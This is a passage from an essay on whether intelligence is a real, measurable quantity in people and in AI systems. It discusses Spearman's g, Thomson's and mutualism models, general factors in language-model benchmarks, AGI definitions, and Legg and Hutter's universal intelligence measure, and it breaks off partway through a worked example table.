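MacCorquodale and Meehl say that psychoanalysts introduced "libido" as a harmless name for a set of sexual needs. Later the same writers had libido flowing, getting dammed up and turning into anxiety, without announcing that they now believed in something that could do these things. MacCorquodale and Meehl object that the nervous system contains no pipes for libido to flow through. They don't mind that it is unobservable, since that objection would rule out much of modern science. Anna could make the same slip. If she first uses "intelligent" to mean "scored at least 80 per cent", and later says that the system's intelligence will enable it to pass any other exam, she is now treating intelligence as a cause.

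The charge about ranking can hold even if every ability is real. Suppose one person scores 130 on a verbal test and 100 on a spatial one, while another scores 105 and 120. If the two tests count equally, the first person has the higher average, 115 to 112.5. If the spatial test counts double, the second person does, 115 to 110. Neither weighting is a mistake, and we can't determine from the scores which one to use.

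### A choice of what counts

Somebody therefore has to choose the tests and decide how to weight them. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that such choices always involve values, because intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent describes it and also expresses approval.

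Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take most of their examples from definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine that matches people across a wide range of tasks. OpenAI defines AGI by performance on "most economically valuable work", which implies that other work matters less. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI* leaves physical tasks out of its well-known definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this puzzling, because physical tasks seem no harder to measure than mental ones. They don't think that value judgments spoil a definition, but they want people to make them openly and let more of the public take part.

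They also say that nobody agrees on what intelligence is because people's values conflict. This is probably true of some disagreements, such as whether tact should count, but it's less convincing for others. Two psychologists could want the same things from schools and still disagree about whether one process or twenty lies behind the scores.

Anna can accept much of this, and only has to give up the idea that everyone is obliged to care about her exam. A legislature makes a political choice when it sets the drink-drive limit, because it weighs deaths against inconvenience and another legislature might choose a different figure. Whether a particular driver exceeds the limit is still a matter of fact. Similarly, Anna's examiners chose to test logic, reading and planning rather than tact and making coffee, but it is still a fact whether the system solved the problems they set.

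Things that people have made can still be real. The philosopher Paul Boghossian explains in *What is social construction?* (TLS, 2001) that to call something socially constructed is to say that it could not have existed if we had not built it, and that we need not have built it, at least in its present form. Money fits this description because a banknote is worth something only if people accept it, yet someone without money can't pay the rent. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking lists money with banks, contracts and the British monarchy as things that nobody bothers to call socially constructed, because everyone knows that people set them up. The phrase becomes interesting only when something seems inevitable. People who use it usually start by saying that the thing need not have existed, or need not be as it is. Many add that it is bad and that we should get rid of it or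 change it radically, but Hacking points out that these are further claims.

He also tells his readers to ask what exactly someone has constructed. A book on the social construction of women refugees in Canada was mainly about the classification "woman refugee", which legislators, lawyers, social workers and the women themselves had helped to shape. Nobody doubted that the women had fled, but the classification still affected them, because a woman who fell outside it could be deported.

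"Gifted" and "slow" are classifications of this kind. Schools could have drawn the lines elsewhere or not at all, and a child may come to see herself differently because of how she is classified. Her ability to do long division doesn't depend on shared belief as money does. Money would be only paper and metal if everyone stopped believing in it, but she could still divide 391 by 17 if everyone stopped believing in intelligence.

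One part of the social criticism is a problem for a strict operational definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite critics who say that teachers' expectations and the fear of confirming a stereotype affect some groups' scores more than others'. If the critics are right, the test understates what people in those groups can do. Anna can say this about them, or about the girl who took an IQ test with a fever, only if she accepts Block's repair. If she does, she and the critics of biased tests can agree.

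### A discarded theory

In October 2025, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compared general intelligence to phlogiston and the aether. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Scientists later abandoned both ideas. Vallor says that general intelligence likewise refers to nothing real, and that "a richer scientific frame" better explains whatever the concept once explained. In the abstract of a later seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, she urges scientists to help drive the concept out of research and policy. She wants policymakers to ask which cluster of capabilities people and the planet need and don't yet have, instead of when AGI will arrive.

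Vallor's target is general intelligence alone. For her comparison with phlogiston to hold, she needs a replacement that explains what general intelligence was supposed to explain. Chemists dropped phlogiston because the theory of oxygen explained both burning and the weight that metals gain when they burn, not because phlogiston was abstract. A list of separate capabilities gives more detail than a single word, but it doesn't explain why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Some theories explain this without any general ability, and if one of them is right, Vallor's comparison will look much stronger.

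Chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, but they still call petrol flammable. MacCorquodale and Meehl mention inflammability, along with solubility and resistance, as a concept that describes what a thing will do under certain conditions without positing anything hidden. If Anna uses "intelligent" in that way, she can keep using it even if psychologists abandon general intelligence as a theory.

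*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (4 gravitons, 2025), by the blogger who reported Vallor's remarks, offers a more commercial reply. He accepts that general intelligence is a mirage as a scientific goal, since computing involves many separate things, such as memory, speed and the quality of training data. But he thinks AGI makes sense as a product, like a word processor. No single science unites everything typists used to do, but people know roughly what word processing means, and the product changed office work without replacing every part of a secretary's job. A machine could likewise do enough intellectual tasks that employers stopped hiring people for them. This answers the charge that AGI is incoherent, but it concedes Vallor's main point, because describing the tasks a product can do doesn't explain how the mind of a person who does them works.

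### Many abilities but no general one

Two prominent AI researchers had a similar argument in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. One of his examples is chess, which people play badly by a computer's standards because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory. In an earlier talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he said we don't notice our limits because the only problems we consider are the ones we can conceive of.

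Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that brains are approximate Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything a computer could compute, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented it.

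LeCun's side replied in writing two months later. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), LeCun among them, say that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem that, roughly, no single learning method is best for every problem. For example, a learner who expects patterns to continue does well where they usually continue and badly where they usually break.

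Goldfeder and colleagues seem to be right about unlimited resources. A cheap laptop with endless memory and time could also compute anything computable, so this kind of generality would hardly distinguish a person from a laptop. But they agree with Hassabis about the kind of generality most people have in mind, since they say that humans can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of incredible things. The remaining dispute is largely about whether "general" may mean "wide-ranging" or has to mean "without limits". They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and they would rather aim for machines that adapt quickly, including to important tasks that people can't do.

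None of this shows whether psychologists are right about a general factor. LeCun is talking about how many kinds of problem humans can solve, whereas psychologists ask whether people who are better at one kind are also better at others. Imagine a species that can do only five things, but whose best members are best at all five. It would be extremely specialised by LeCun's standard, and a psychologist would find a very strong general factor. LeCun's claim would count against psychologists only if they had said that people can solve any problem, which a correlation between test scores does not imply.

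### Strength, and doing without the word

Intelligence might be a useful concept even if no single thing underlies it. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares it to strength. When he says that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, gripping and so on. One word is a useful shorthand for all this because the comparisons nearly always go the same way. They might not for Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, and insisting that one of them is objectively stronger would take the concept too far. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

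Alexander also says that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win a fight. His defense of "intelligence" would likewise fail if mental abilities were unrelated, but he reports a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and math parts of the SAT, the American college admissions test. For comparison, he gives a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. This comparison slightly favors strength, since two hands are more alike than an arm and a leg, but 0.72 is clearly high enough to make "intelligence" a useful shorthand.

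His defence doesn't settle why abilities go together. He suggests several reasons, including schooling, health, age, genes and brain size. He says brain size correlates with intelligence at about 0.2, so it could explain at most about 4 per cent of the variation (0.2 squared). Clara could accept all of these causes and still say that there is no single power behind the scores, but she would have to stop saying that the word "intelligence" is useless.

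The defence also has to work separately for machines. Alexander points out that GPT-4 beat GPT-2 at both verbal and mathematical problems, which suggests that abilities correlate across those systems too. Chess programs don't fit this pattern, since they could beat every human player long before they could read a newspaper. Calling such a program "more intelligent than Carlsen" would be like calling a car jack stronger than Tyson because it can lift more, even though it can't fight.

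When the shorthand is in doubt, an argument can sometimes do without it. The philosopher David Chalmers showed how in *The Singularity* (2010), which examines the argument that a machine more intelligent than people could design a still more intelligent one, and so on until machines were far more intelligent than we are. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that talk of intelligence growing exponentially assumes that all intelligences can be ordered along a line. Chalmers thought the argument could avoid relying on a single measure of intelligence. It needs some capacity, which he calls G, such that a system with more G is at least correspondingly better at making systems with still more G. It also needs some capacity that we care about, such as scientific skill, that increases when G increases enough. The argument doesn't require either capacity to count as "intelligence".

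Anna could do the same. A firm that wants help planning deliveries can ask whether the system plans deliveries well. Clara need not object to that question, and Ben could answer it without saying whether the system thinks. But even after naming the capacities, we still need evidence that they go together. Chalmers's argument fails if gains in G don't bring gains in anything we care about, and the firm learns little from Anna's exam if systems that solve puzzles about planning often fail at planning deliveries.

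## Whether test scores point to one underlying thing

People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic, at rotating shapes in their heads and at remembering lists. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.5, people who do better than 84 per cent of the population on one test will, on average, do better than about 69 per cent on another.

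Clara, who thinks intelligence is a fiction, can accept all of this. The dispute is about what produces the pattern. Boring assumed that every test draws on a common factor, but at least two other mechanisms can produce exactly the same correlations.

### One factor behind four tests

Charles Spearman had proposed much the same explanation for school marks in 1904. He attributed them to a general ability and unrelated special abilities, and added only some luck on the day. In his explanation, if marks in English and mathematics go together, the general ability must be the reason.

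Suppose that four tests (of vocabulary, arithmetic, shapes and memory) all correlate at 0.5 with one another. A psychologist rescales each test so that its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is 1. The total variance is then 4. She looks for the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this variance as a single number can. By convention the squares of the weights add up to 1, and since the four tests are on a par here, each gets a weight of ½. To find the variance of the weighted sum, she counts ¼ for each test and ¼ × 0.5 for each of the 12 ordered pairs of different tests:

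4 × ¼ + 12 × ¼ × 0.5 = 2.5

The component accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5 per cent. If the tests had been unrelated, no single component could have accounted for more than 25 per cent. But the component is only the four scores added up and rescaled, so the 62.5 per cent summarises the correlations without explaining them.

Spearman's model does try to explain them. Call the general ability g, and write each score as

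score = 0.71 × g + 0.71 × (whatever is special to that test)

where g and the special parts are independent and each has a variance of 1. The number in front of g is the test's loading, and 0.71 is roughly the square root of a half. Two tests have only g in common, so their correlation is the product of their loadings, 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. One hidden quantity therefore reproduces the whole table. It accounts for 50 per cent of the variance, which is less than the component's 62.5 per cent because the component, being a sum of the tests, also picks up some of what is special to each.

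The model can be tested, because if it is true, vocabulary and arithmetic scores should be uncorrelated among people with the same g. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that Spearman's data came close to fitting this prediction, but that larger and more varied collections of tests did not. Psychologists kept g and added narrower factors beneath it, such as verbal and spatial ability, to account for the remaining correlations.

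### A thousand abilities and no general one

In the 1910s, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a table like this one could arise with no general ability at all. Imagine that everyone has 1,000 separate abilities, all equally important and completely independent, so that being good at one is no guide to any other. Each test uses 500 of them, picked at random, and a person's score is their sum. Any two tests will share about 250 abilities. If N is the total number of abilities, the expected correlation is the number shared divided by the number that each test uses:

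(N/4) / (N/2) = 0.5

The overlap between two particular tests might be 243 or 260, so the correlations would vary slightly, nearly all between 0.47 and 0.53. Otherwise, the table is the same as the one Spearman's model produced. The first principal component again accounts for 62.5 per cent of the variance, and a single factor with loadings of 0.71 again fits. Yet no single ability underlies the tests. About 62 of the thousand appear in all four tests, and if the psychologist added six more tests, only about one would appear in all ten.

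The sum of a person's thousand abilities is still a general quantity. It correlates with each test at 0.71, exactly as g does. When the psychologist estimates each person's g, she is estimating this sum. But nobody uses the sum to solve a problem. Like a decathlon total, it goes up because its parts go up, and treating it as their cause would be the mistake Gould called reification.

Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model with 11 invented tests, the number in an older edition of the Wechsler scale, a leading IQ test. Each test used between 1 and 500 abilities from a shared pool, plus between 1 and 500 of its own, for a total of 2,766 independent abilities. He gave 1,000 imaginary people random amounts of each ability and added these up to get their test scores. One factor accounted for 47.8 per cent of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and the results easily passed a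 standard test of whether a single factor is enough. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times, the average share was lower, at 29 per cent.

He doesn't claim that minds work this way, and he admits that his artificial g is too strong, since real IQ scores fail the single-factor test that his artificial scores passed. But he argues that if a large general factor can appear when every cause is separate, its appearance in real scores is no reason to believe in a single cause. This seems right, though, as he also says, it leaves open whether such a cause exists.

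Shalizi's second claim is much weaker. He says that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists build them to, and guesses that nobody would now accept a new test that didn't agree with the Wechsler. In *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard replies with tests whose designers had no interest in g or hoped to avoid it. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery treated g as a statistical artefact and set out to measure separate abilities, yet its 29 tests all correlate positively, with correlations ranging from 0.05 to 0.73. In a study of twins raised apart, the twins and their relatives took 42 tests from three unrelated batteries, and all 861 correlations were positive. In another study, the tasks that Jean Piaget devised to study stages of childhood, not to rank children, also shared a strong general factor, though the sample included an unusual number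 of children with learning disabilities, which tends to inflate correlations.

These examples make it hard to believe that testers manufactured the positive manifold. Designers still decide what counts as a mental test, and Dalliard himself dismisses the "bodily-kinesthetic intelligence" of dancers and athletes as a misuse of the word "intelligence". But tests of what most people would call mental abilities correlate whether or not anyone wants them to. This doesn't refute Thomson's model, which never relied on careful selection of tests. Tests that draw on overlapping abilities will correlate whatever their designers intended.

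### Abilities that help one another

The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, explains the correlations between test scores by proposing that abilities start out independent and strengthen one another as children develop. For example, a child who reads well gets more out of a mathematics textbook, and a good memory helps a child pick up words faster.

In a simplified version with four abilities, each ability would reach a certain level by itself, and these levels are unrelated. With help from the others, each ends up at its own level plus 0.16 times the sum of the other three's final levels. A child who would have been ten points above average in vocabulary and average in everything else ends up 11.3 points above average in vocabulary and 2.7 above in arithmetic, shapes and memory. Across a large group of children, the four final abilities correlate at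 0.5. A psychologist who tested them would find the same table as in the two earlier cases, and the same 62.5 per cent.

In 2014, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom argued that if mutualism explains the positive manifold, Boring's much-mocked definition of intelligence as whatever the tests measure was right after all. Their argument depends on the difference between a factor and a component. In Spearman's model, g is a factor, something in the person that the tests detect. A psychologist can replace one vocabulary test with another and still measure the same g, perhaps more or less precisely. If mutualism is true, no such factor exists, and the general score is a component, an index like the Dow Jones average of share prices. The average summarizes how certain companies' shares are doing and does not make any of them rise. Replacing one company with another produces a slightly different index,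 even if it nearly always moves with the old one. In the same way, the tests define intelligence as a score, because there is no further quantity for the score to measure.

"Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously" accepts Boring's definition but rejects the common factor he believed in. If there is no such factor, looking for a gene or brain region for g would be like looking for the place in the body where health is. Particular abilities, such as working memory, could still have a definite basis in the brain. There would also be no correct way to weight the tests, so testers could choose whatever weights best predicted success at school or work.

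By that standard, they say, a score might include the number of books someone owns. Here their view departs furthest from what most people mean by intelligence. Owning books might well predict a child's marks, and might help to improve them, but few people would say that a child whose books were stolen had become less intelligent. Shalizi jokingly suggests a similar score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks, which would probably predict success in life better than IQ alone. If prediction is the only test, it's hard to see what is wrong with his score. A defender of the index has to restrict it to mental abilities, and so needs a way to decide which abilities are mental that doesn't rely on prediction.

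Dalliard thinks the choice between these models matters less than it seems. A person's height is just the combined length of several bones, yet people really do differ in height. Similarly, Thomson's model would describe what g consists of without giving a reason to deny that g exists. Dalliard also points out how much the general score predicts. In one large English study, g at age 11 accounted for about 59 per cent of the differences in mathematics results at 16, and about 18 per cent in art and design. Clara can agree with nearly all of this, since an index can be real and predict a great deal. But "because of her high g" explains why a pupil did well in mathematics only if g is more than a summary of how well she does at such things.

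### Telling the models apart

All of these models produce the same table, so psychologists need other evidence, such as the effects of brain damage, to choose between them. Jensen, in a passage that Dalliard quotes, argued that Thomson's model has trouble explaining patients who lose one ability almost completely but keep another that normally goes with it. If two tests rely on many of the same elements, destroying the elements behind one should harm the other. Jensen compared the brain to two electric motors running off one battery. Both slow as the battery runs down, but one can break without affecting the other.

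The argument counts against the simplest version of the model, in which abilities simply add up. In the example with 1,000 abilities, an injury that destroyed only the 250 that test A doesn't share with test B would leave B untouched, but it would also leave A half intact. To explain a total loss, a defender of Thomson could say that some abilities are indispensable. For example, someone who loses her sight will fail a test of printed shapes however well she reasons. Jensen raised other puzzles for the model. For example, vocabulary correlates more highly with arranging patterned blocks than repeating digits forwards does with repeating them backwards, even though the two digit tasks seem to have far more in common.

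Another of Dalliard's arguments against Thomson's model seems to fail. When researchers extracted a general factor from each of the three batteries in the twin study, they could not tell the three factors apart statistically. Dalliard says the factors should differ under Thomson's model, because each battery would sample different abilities. But if every test in two batteries draws on a random half of the same thousand abilities, any two tests will correlate at about 0.5, whether or not they are in the same battery, and one factor will fit them all. The finding would count against Thomson's model only if the batteries drew on largely separate pools of abilities.

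Training offers a more direct test of mutualism. If abilities strengthen one another, improving one should eventually improve the rest. In Spearman's model, practice that improves only the special part of a test should not affect other tests. Dalliard cites a review which found that working-memory training improved the trained skills for a while but did not improve more distant ones. This favours Spearman, though perhaps only slightly. In the four-ability example, a ten-point advantage in vocabulary gave a child only 2.7 points elsewhere over a whole childhood, so a few weeks of training that raised one skill by two or three points might produce benefits too small to detect. Following children for years would be more informative. If their abilities start out independent, as the mutualism model assumes, the correlations between them should be weak at first and then grow, whereas a single cause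 present from birth should produce correlations from the start.

The best evidence for a single cause would be to find it. If g were a property of the brain that neuroscientists could measure without giving anyone a test, the correlations between tests should disappear among people who had the same amount of it. Nothing found so far comes near this. Brain size, for example, correlates with overall intelligence at 0.2. If it correlated equally with each of the four tests, holding it constant would lower the correlations between them only from 0.50 to about 0.48.

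### General factors in language models

Anna still needs evidence that the positive manifold found in humans also holds for machines. Researchers have looked for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions for AI systems) as a test.

In the published version of their study, Ilić and Gignac used scores downloaded in March 2024. They removed near-copies from an initial set of 3,862 models, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, reasoning and factual knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, well above the human figure. A general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

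More recent studies also find a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected results for 39 models released up to December 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of its main benchmarks, and among those the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

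These high figures aren't surprising, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample spans a few years. Krakauer therefore subtracted the score he would expect from each model's release date. The first component's share fell to 77 per cent, which means that models that beat expectations for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others too. He also thinks the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent among eight models from the year to March 2024, and 64 per cent among four released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. The newest models were also getting close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, and a test can't correlate strongly with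 anything when all the models get nearly the same mark.

Model size might also explain the pattern. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford master's thesis, Ryan Kearns analysed 19 kinds of task from a public leaderboard. A single factor explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. He thinks this factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in a model. Developers choose how many there are before training. His figures support a weaker claim, since size accounts for about 47 per cent of the differences in factor scores. When he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as in people.

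Kearns also built a model that includes size and rescales the scores so that gains near the top of the range count for more. Instead of one dominant factor, he found two large ones, with 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. When he rescaled the scores but left size out, he got almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent. So the dominance of a single factor in these data seems to depend more on the scale used for the scores than on whether the model includes size.

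Anna can reasonably infer from these studies that a language model that is better than its rivals at mathematics is probably also better at answering questions about law. The explanation could be anything that good models have in common, including size, training data, or a well-funded developer. Since the correlations describe differences between models, they cannot reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model scored zero on some test, that test would have no variance and would drop out of the analysis, however important the ability was.

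### A human taxonomy applied to machines

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such weaknesses. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take these abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a taxonomy that psychologists drew up from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The taxonomy puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues leave g out and give ten broad abilities 10 points each.

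"A Definition of AGI" scores two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, at 27 and 57 out of 100. The total is the sum of ten abilities, each marked out of 10. GPT-5 got 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning on the spot, 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knows, and 3 for speed. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. A person with GPT-5's profile would be very good at mathematics but unable to remember someone they met yesterday. A factor analysis of the two models would have missed this deficit, because the method relies on differences between scores and both models scored zero.

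The total is an index in van der Maas's sense, and someone had to choose the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 points for quickness while being unable to retain anything between sessions, and asks whether such a system can be generally intelligent. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 52 per cent. If memory storage were required, GPT-5 would fail however well it did elsewhere. We can't determine which rule is right from the human correlations or the taxonomy.

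*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition for taking its ten areas from earlier psychological theory, which stops developers from quietly dropping the areas where a favoured system does badly. The paper adds that the definition's authors later chose how to adapt the tests for machines and how to weight them, and that these choices deserve separate scrutiny.

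A more basic problem is that the human categories may not fit machines. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 benchmarks to fall into four groups from the same taxonomy: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge. The statistical model with four groups failed. They found a general factor and only one narrower group, which combined reading and specialised knowledge. The researchers had assigned benchmarks to groups by judgment, which may be why the model failed. Still, nobody has shown that the abilities that are distinct in people are also distinct in language models.

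Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, think this is reason enough to stop drawing conclusions about machines from human tests. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may show a number, but if it showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot had died. Their more technical argument uses measurement invariance, a condition that psychologists check before comparing groups of people. They write a person's score on one test item as

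score = α + λ × trait + noise

where α reflects how easy the item is and λ, the loading, how strongly the item depends on the trait. A test is invariant if people with the same amount of the trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. If α or λ differs between groups, equal scores may not mean equal amounts of the trait.

Repeating a list of digits shows how this can go wrong. People do this using a limited memory that they also need for reasoning, so λ is well above zero. A tape recorder can repeat ten thousand digits perfectly, but we would learn nothing about how well recorders reason by comparing their scores on this task.

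Haznitrama and colleagues found a less extreme mismatch with a task in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid looking again in a box that can't contain one. On the hard picture version, people averaged 0.88 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves, and they scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of them. The language models always had a complete record, yet several scored close to zero on that version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to the pictures, although the description contained no new information. Only 11 people took part, so the human averages are rough, but the pattern suggests that the test mostly measures memory in people and something else in the models, perhaps the ability to read a picture and use what is in it.

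The objection applies when Anna infers from the score that the machine has the attribute the same score would indicate in a person. It doesn't apply to claims about which tasks a system can do. Sühr and colleagues say researchers have to establish what a test measures in machines before interpreting the result, and that this will probably require tests designed for machines. They do not claim to know that machines lack the attributes these tests measure in people.

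Most designers of AI benchmarks have not gone that far. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2 per cent came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were of concepts that are disputed or have no clear definition. Only 17.1 per cent used any random sampling to choose questions, while 12.3 per cent relied entirely on easily available material. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Anna's examiners could easily estimate their uncertainty. If their 200 problems are a random sample of the kind they care about, the system's 91 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Showing that the problems measure intelligence is harder. Bean and colleagues found that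 53.4 per cent of the articles contained some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, which is what Cronbach and Meehl had asked of psychological tests in 1955.

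## The comparison with centrifugal force

GPT-5's total of 57 out of 100 depends on how someone chose to weight ten abilities, but that doesn't by itself show that the total is arbitrary. The size of the centrifugal force also depends on a choice, the choice of reference frame. Physicists call the force fictitious, yet they routinely calculate with it and get correct predictions.

Suppose a car takes a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and a 70 kg passenger ends up pressed against the right-hand door. Physicists can describe this from more than one standpoint, or frame of reference. In the road's frame, the passenger would carry on in a straight line if nothing touched her, but the door keeps pushing her into the bend. Keeping a mass m moving at speed v round a circle of radius r takes an inward force of

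mv²/r = 70 × 20² / 50 = 560 newtons

which is roughly the weight of a 57 kg person. If we ignore friction with the seat, the door supplies all of it. No outward force acts on her.

In the car's frame she is sitting still, although the door is pushing her inwards with 560 newtons. By Newton's laws, a body should accelerate if something pushes it and no other force balances the push. To use those laws inside the car, physicists therefore add an outward force of 560 newtons, called centrifugal force, which balances the door's push.

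They call it fictitious partly because no body exerts it. The door pushes the passenger and the Earth pulls her down, but nothing pulls her outwards. (She pushes outwards on the door, also with 560 newtons, but that force acts on the door, not on her.) Another reason is that the centrifugal force vanishes in the road's frame, whereas the door's push is 560 newtons in both frames.

Engineers use centrifugal force because it simplifies their calculations. If a laboratory centrifuge spins a tube 10 centimetres from its axis at 3,000 turns a minute, the contents behave as if gravity were about a thousand times stronger. An engineer can then work out how fast particles will settle, much as she would for a jar on a shelf. She could get the same answer in the laboratory's frame of reference, but she would have to account for each particle's circular motion.

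Christiaan Huygens, who named centrifugal force in 1659, and Newton both thought it belonged to the moving body. In 1746 Daniel Bernoulli showed that its size depends on the point one chooses to measure the motion around, and later physicists came to treat it as fictitious, a product of the frame of reference. Newton's calculation that the force at the equator is 1/289 as strong as gravity is still right.

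Scientists can therefore introduce a quantity by convention, and its value can depend on a chosen standpoint yet still be definite and give correct predictions. If Clara calls intelligence made up only because scores depend on somebody's choices, she has to say the same of centrifugal force. But before Anna can use the comparison, she has to say what corresponds to the reference frame in the case of intelligence.

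### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure that makes the choice explicit. They start from the idea, which MIRI later borrowed, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and may change its guess.

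An agent's intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent, or strictly the rule it uses to choose an action given everything that has happened so far, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. The formula does not depend on how the agent works inside.

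Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test continue with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take to show that using the razor is part of being intelligent.

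They also point out that the intelligent choice is sometimes not the successful one. A man might lay out twenty $10 notes, point to them one at a time, and hand over each one the player says yes to. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player will be saying yes every time. But if the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth, a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. A measure of intelligence should not reward this kind of luck very often, so simple games in which following the pattern works count for more than games with a strange exception.

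*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One can accept the razor as advice about what to believe and still doubt that skill in simple environments should dominate a score. In a footnote to its working definition, MIRI suggests that the weights could reflect what people care about. Its examples are caring more about whether a machine can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about what it can achieve in our solar system than inside a black hole.

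Even someone who accepts the razor still has to choose a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter define K relative to this machine because a program's length depends on the computer it is written for. A chess program can be very short if the machine has the rules of chess built in, but otherwise it has to include them. The reference machine therefore corresponds to the frame of reference in the comparison with centrifugal force.

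Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent B's is 0.4 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. On one reference machine, the maze takes 1 bit to describe and the card game takes 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the description lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

| | Weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
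|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.475 | 0.213 |
| Agent B | 0.300 | 0.450 |

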